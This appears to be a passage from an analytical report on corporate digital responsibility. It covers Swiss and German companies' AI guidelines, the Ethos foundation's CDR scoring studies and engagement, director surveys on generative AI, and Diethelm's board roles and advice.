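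Kugler recommended turning principles into measurable requirements. A company could, for instance, require that a system's rate of false alarms differ by no more than five percent between two groups. This improves on a promise to be fair, but it leaves some questions unanswered. Voice software could make equally few mistakes about men and women and still reveal people's depression to an employer. Someone also has to decide whether 73 percent is good enough for a city's residents.

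Swisscom, the fourth company, now has its teams fill in a questionnaire that places each AI system in one of four risk classes, from prohibited to minimal. The class determines what the teams have to do. The criteria come from the EU's AI Act, with some additions by Swisscom, and the company records its decisions for auditors. This is probably faster and easier to check than the hearing of 2019. It is also closer to legal compliance, and people may never ask awkward questions about a project rated harmless.

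It is unclear whether the Data Ethics Board still exists, perhaps under another name. Kugler does not mention it, and neither does Swisscom's *ESG framework & ethics*, an overview from early 2026 that lists a data governance system and seven best practices for digital responsibility. In 2020, Diethelm had predicted that companies would want to simplify their committees after the initial phase. It is also unclear what became of Mobiliar's Data Board, though the insurer's interview for the starter kit shows that it was still interested in the subject around 2022.

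Niklas Obermann, Daniel Lupp and Uta Wilkens examined what the 40 large German companies in the DAX share index had published about AI, for the journal issue *Responsible and Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, edited by Güldenberg, Wilkens and Stoneham (2026). They found no public guidelines at 21 of the companies. Another eight named principles, mostly technical, without explaining them in detail. Only 11 had comprehensive guidelines that also dealt with employees and the organisation.

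SAP belongs to this last group, with several committees and offices for the task, although its policy covers only four of the researchers' eight criteria. Deutsche Telekom's policy covers all eight. Continental has "AI owners" responsible for applying its guidelines, much as the white paper's third step suggests.

The researchers collected documents in late 2023 and again in late 2024, and found little change, even though the AI Act had come into force in between. Their study covers what companies publish, and companies may do more or less than they publish. Six of the 21 companies without public guidelines said they had internal ones.

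## Investors and boards of directors take up the subject, 2019 to 2026

In a 2019 essay for The Philanthropist, Diethelm connected digital ethics with the environment. She wrote that digitalisation must follow the UN's Sustainable Development Goals, 17 aims for the world up to 2030, or existing problems would get worse. She relied on two reports from the same year, one by the German Advisory Council on Global Change and one by the research initiative TWI2050. Both concluded that digital change would speed up the use of energy and resources unless policymakers actively shaped it.

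Diethelm did not explain why more efficient technology should use more resources. The usual reason is that people use more of something when it becomes cheaper. If software cuts the energy used per home delivery by 20 percent and deliveries then grow by 50 percent, total energy use rises by 20 percent. A single company can do little about this. Diethelm asked who had the money and independence to stand up to business, and answered that charities did. Pension funds also have money, and they own shares in the businesses concerned, which gives them a vote but makes them less independent.

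### Where digital conduct fits ESG, and where it doesn't

Many investors judge companies by ESG criteria, which cover environmental effects, social effects and governance, meaning how a company is run and supervised. Digital conduct falls under all three. For the supermarket with the loyalty card, environmental effects come from the electricity and hardware behind the card. Social effects include customers paying more without knowing why and cashiers losing their jobs to self-service tills. Governance concerns whether the board of directors knows what the analysts do with the data and whether anyone has prepared for a cyberattack.

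The fit is good for cyberattacks, which harm both customers and shareholders, but much worse for pricing. In the earlier bookshop example, the extra profit from individual prices came from one customer and would go to the shareholders. An investor who uses ESG criteria only to avoid losses has no reason to object unless a scandal or a fine is likely. Federated Hermes (2025), an asset manager with its own expectations on digital governance, argues that the financial stakes are already significant and rising, and that companies should set up guardrails because regulation often lags behind the technology. This is close to Diethelm's argument about trust and, like hers, does not cover cases where customers never find out.

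Digital responsibility is also harder to measure than carbon emissions. Emissions are measured in tonnes, so investors can compare them between companies and from year to year. There is no such unit for manipulation or unfair treatment, so investors mostly have to ask whether a company has a policy against them.

### Ethos makes it a shareholder demand

The Ethos foundation has more than 250 members, most of them Swiss pension funds. Its company, Ethos Services, sells investment funds, voting recommendations and engagement (talks in which shareholders press a company to change its conduct). In November 2020 the foundation published a paper on corporate digital responsibility for the chairs of large listed Swiss companies. Ethos's director, Vincent Kaufmann, said in a statement that the subject was now part of good governance and of the ESG criteria that responsible investors must consider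 (Ethos, 2020).

The Ethos paper contains a striking comparison. In September 2020 Google, Amazon, Facebook, Apple and Microsoft made up 14 percent of the MSCI World, a global share index, while all 54 energy companies in the index made up less than 3 percent. An investor who watched oil companies closely and ignored data was missing a much larger part of the portfolio. The paper sets out seven principles for companies:

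1. Establish a public code of digital responsibility.
2. Be transparent about digital practices and their footprint.
3. Meet the highest standards of data processing and protection.
4. Establish ethical principles for the use of AI.
5. Exclude sensitive activities, such as work on autonomous weapons or hidden influence on people's behaviour.
6. Ensure a fair transition for employees and society.
7. Help reduce the environmental footprint of digital technology.

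Some of this went well beyond Swiss law. Ethos wanted companies to obtain free and informed consent before storing personal data, and advised them to follow the EU's stricter data protection rules voluntarily. It also wrote that companies should not use software that makes decisions on its own unless they can guarantee that it is free of bias. Taken literally, that would rule out nearly all hiring software, since nobody can give such a guarantee for software or for human recruiters.

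Pension funds have a particular interest in the sixth principle. Their income depends partly on contributions from wages, and Ethos has warned that a sharp fall in employment could undermine the pension system. On kmu.admin.ch, Kaufmann urged companies to soften the social effects of generative AI.

### What the scores measure

From 2021 to 2023, Ethos and the British rating firm EthicsGrade studied the companies in the SMI Expanded, an index of about 50 large and medium-sized Swiss companies. By the time Ethos (2022) published the first results, it had made digital responsibility a regular topic in its talks with Swiss companies.

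Ethos' *Corporate Digital Responsibility of SMI Expanded Index Companies* (2023) describes the method. Companies had three months to fill in a questionnaire, while analysts at EthicsGrade answered the same questions from websites, annual reports and other public documents. They then combined the two sets of answers. The 2023 study covered 50 companies and used 122 questions. Of these, 98 counted towards the score, each worth between 0.4 and 1.5 points, for a maximum of 100.

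| Year | Companies that answered | Average score | Average from public information alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 12 | 10.5 | 8.5 |
| 2022 | 18 | 22.8 | 11.2 |
| 2023 | 16 | 27.5 | 15.6 |

The two averages for 2023 differ by 11.9 points, or 595 points over 50 companies. In the individual scores, the 16 companies that answered that year gained about 31 points each, eight that had answered only in earlier years gained about 11 each, and the other 26, which had never answered, gained nothing. The eight evidently kept some credit because Ethos had filled in the forms in advance with answers from earlier years.

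Zurich Insurance scored 14.9 points in 2021, when it did not take part, and 72 in 2022, when it did, according to the figures in SocietyByte. Even in 2023, it earned only 23.3 points for its public documents. The overall average rose 17 points in two years, with about seven coming from public information and ten from what companies told Ethos privately.

Companies also seem to have learned how to answer. The 12 that responded in 2021 gained only about eight points each by answering, while the 18 that responded in 2022 gained about 31 each, although the method had not changed. Fuller answers are a simpler explanation than such a large change in conduct within a year, though some of the respondents were new and some companies may have improved.

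Ethos acknowledges that the study is "not a field survey". The public score measures disclosure, and the total score adds what companies say about themselves. In 2023, 40 companies said they were limiting the environmental impact of their digital technology, but only two said they accurately measured its carbon footprint. Some of the answers are unflattering, which makes them more credible. Only four companies said they helped former employees pay for retraining, down from nine in 2021.

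A low score may also be very weak evidence of bad conduct. In the section on sensitive activities, 32 companies got no points, although Ethos thought it unlikely that Swiss listed companies would use AI for reprehensible purposes. A company that has never considered building autonomous weapons can apparently lose points for not saying so. Companies could mark a question as irrelevant to their industry, but Ethos does not explain how this affected their scores.

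Ethos defends disclosure by arguing that a public promise commits a company and lets outsiders spot contradictions. This is reasonable, and the public score is probably the more useful of the two because anyone can check the documents behind it. But the score doesn't show investors whether a company with a good code treats its customers better than one without.

It is also unclear how much of the improvement was due to Ethos. After the second study, Ethos (2023) wrote that its dialogue was beginning to produce results. But 22 companies that were in the study in both 2021 and 2023 never answered the questionnaire, and their scores, based only on public information, still rose by about six points on average. The average public score of all companies rose by about seven points. Some of the 22 may have listened to Ethos without answering the questionnaire, but the new data protection law and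 the growing number of cyberattacks would have given them reason to publish more anyway.

### Engagement by 2025

Since 2024 Ethos has collected the data itself as part of its ESG ratings. It had announced that it would use only public information from then on, so companies no longer gain points by answering privately. Ethos' *Engagement Services Zusammenfassung der Aktivitäten 2025* (2026) gives the results for 2025. These are best compared with the public figures for 2023, though different people collected the two sets of data.

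The share of companies with a cybersecurity strategy rose from 78 to 90 percent, the share with a chief digital officer or similar post from 38 to 53 percent, and the share with ethical principles for AI from 10 to 16 percent. Only 6 percent, about three companies, had published principles of digital responsibility. Two of them, Georg Fischer and Baloise, had already published a code by 2023. Ethos had been requesting such principles since 2020 and considers this one of its most important demands.

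Ethos, which itself sells engagement services, called the 6 percent clearly insufficient. But in 2025 it recorded only nine activities on digital responsibility in Switzerland, aimed at 47 companies, compared with 370 on climate change, aimed at 150. None of the general meeting speeches it summarises for that year dealt with digital responsibility. Ethos also has less leverage on this subject than on executive pay, where shareholders vote regularly and a vote against the company often leads to talks.

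Ethos was more active abroad, with 38 activities. It joined other investors in writing to large platforms such as Amazon and Meta after a 2025 ranking of how well technology companies respect digital rights. Microsoft scored highest, at 50 percent, and Amazon lowest, at 27 percent. Ethos has not quite settled where the subject belongs in ESG either, since the same document lists digital responsibility under governance at the beginning and reports the results under social matters.

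### Diethelm's seats on boards

According to the paper, it is based mainly on research by Jean-Henry Morin, Johan Rochel and Eva Thelisson. Diethelm joined the board of directors of Ethos Services on 13 June 2019 (Ethos, 2019), more than a year before the paper, and the foundation's board in June 2020 (Ethos, 2020), but these dates alone do not show that she was responsible for the work. At the launch, Kaufmann presented the principles and Diethelm took part in the panel discussion, according to the event programme.

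There is no sign that Diethelm worked on the studies. Matthias Narr of Ethos presented the second one at her own Shift conference in 2023. Michael Wade of IMD gave a talk on AI and corporate digital responsibility at the 2025 meeting of the foundation's members (Ethos 2025). As a director, Diethelm shares responsibility for the general course of Ethos, but that does not mean she wrote its demands.

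She has also been a member of its committee for ESG and digitalisation, according to Ethos' *Foundation board*. The committee's remit (Ethos, 2023) deals mainly with Ethos' own technology, staff and environmental footprint, although the committee's name suggests a link with the studies.

Diethelm was on the board in August 2024 and probably still is. Ethos (2026) reports that all sitting members were re-elected in 2025 and again in June 2026, but does not name them. Diethelm, who also advises boards of directors, became vice-chair of the planning company Metron in 2021 and a director of the regional bank Sparkasse Schwyz in 2022.

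### AI at work

People analytics is the use of employee data to guide decisions about staff. At the 2023 Shift conference, Diethelm said that a company's culture and goals matter most, according to SocietyByte's summary. She compared Amazon with Swiss Post, which both work in logistics but approach people analytics differently. She wanted employers to explain the technology's purpose, who benefits from it and which values guide its use. The Data Innovation Alliance's code of ethics was one possible guide.

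The summary gives no details of the two companies' practices, but the purpose of collecting data about staff matters. A warehouse that records how many parcels each worker handles in an hour can use the same figures to find badly placed shelves or to dismiss the slowest workers. Explaining the purpose helps staff only if the company keeps to it, and an employee who dislikes the explanation can't easily opt out. A company with a harsh culture could meet Diethelm's demand for openness by admitting that it is harsh.

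In the 2023 Ethos study, ten Swiss companies said they had taken outside advice on using digital technology responsibly to manage staff, and seven said they let employees see the methods and decisions of AI systems used for this purpose. In 2021, only one company said it did either.

### What directors know about generative AI

The company directors' association swissVR, Deloitte and the Lucerne University of Applied Sciences surveyed 391 Swiss directors in May and June 2024. swissVR's *Generative künstliche Intelligenz* (2024) reports that 70 percent had discussed generative AI on their board in the previous 12 months. Only 43 percent thought their board knew enough about it, and only 25 percent said management regularly reported to the board on how the company used it.

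According to the directors, 86 percent of companies had carried out an internal audit of generative AI, even though about a third of those surveyed represented firms with fewer than 50 employees. This is hard to reconcile with the preceding figures. Some directors probably defined an audit more loosely than the survey intended. Only 17 percent of companies had a person check everything the AI produced.

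In an interview for the same publication, Diethelm said that supervising these risks is part of risk management, a duty the board of directors cannot delegate. She recommended that boards discuss the opportunities and risks of AI at least once a year, perhaps at a retreat, and include enough members with digital knowledge from different angles. Kriti Sharma of Thomson Reuters, interviewed alongside her, went further and wanted an AI expert, or at least an adviser, on every board that lacks the knowledge. Diethelm's advice is easier for a small company to follow, but once a year, which she called a minimum, is not much for a technology that changes so quickly.

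For the company as a whole, she recommended a specific and readable AI guideline, a person or team to answer questions, and training. These resemble three of the five steps in the 2019 white paper. She did not mention the other two, an independent ethics board and outside tests of acceptance, but the interviewer did not ask about them.

Diethelm's reasoning became more commercial between 2019 and 2024. In 2019 she warned companies that customers may not accept everything that is feasible. In 2024 she told directors that what generative AI makes possible is not always sensible or profitable. Directors will find the second warning easier to act on, but it gives them no reason to reject a practice that is profitable and unfair.

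She still saw ethical problems, because AI can produce plausible falsehoods and people can use it to imitate someone's voice or face without permission. She thought the poor working conditions and environmental damage behind AI tools were underestimated, and said the tools' providers needed to act. This is the closest the interview comes to her 2019 argument about resources. Companies that buy the tools could also act, by considering these problems when they choose suppliers. In the 2023 Ethos study, 18 companies said they considered long-term energy use when buying computer equipment.

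Two podcasts add little to this. Ethos (2024) introduced an April episode with Diethelm by calling the digital responsibility of Swiss companies rather disappointing, but that was the host's description. The introduction attributes only one view to her, that digital tools pose countless challenges for businesses. In March 2026 she was due to appear in a live podcast at the HR Festival in Zurich, titled "Discrimination, Black Box, False Promises: Why AI Quickly Becomes a Risk". A black box is a system whose decisions nobody can trace. The HR Festival entry does not describe her argument, which cannot be inferred from the title.

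Diethelm has said little about AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, apart from mentioning the concern about their safety to Netzwoche. She holds that people remain responsible for any harm, but that doesn't establish what an agent may do without approval. Her 2024 advice that staff should always check what AI produces works for a draft email, but not for one an agent has already sent. In 2023, Ethos had asked companies the more practical question of whether they could switch an automated process to manual at any time or stop a decision made with AI. Eight of the 50 companies told Ethos they could, but none said so publicly.
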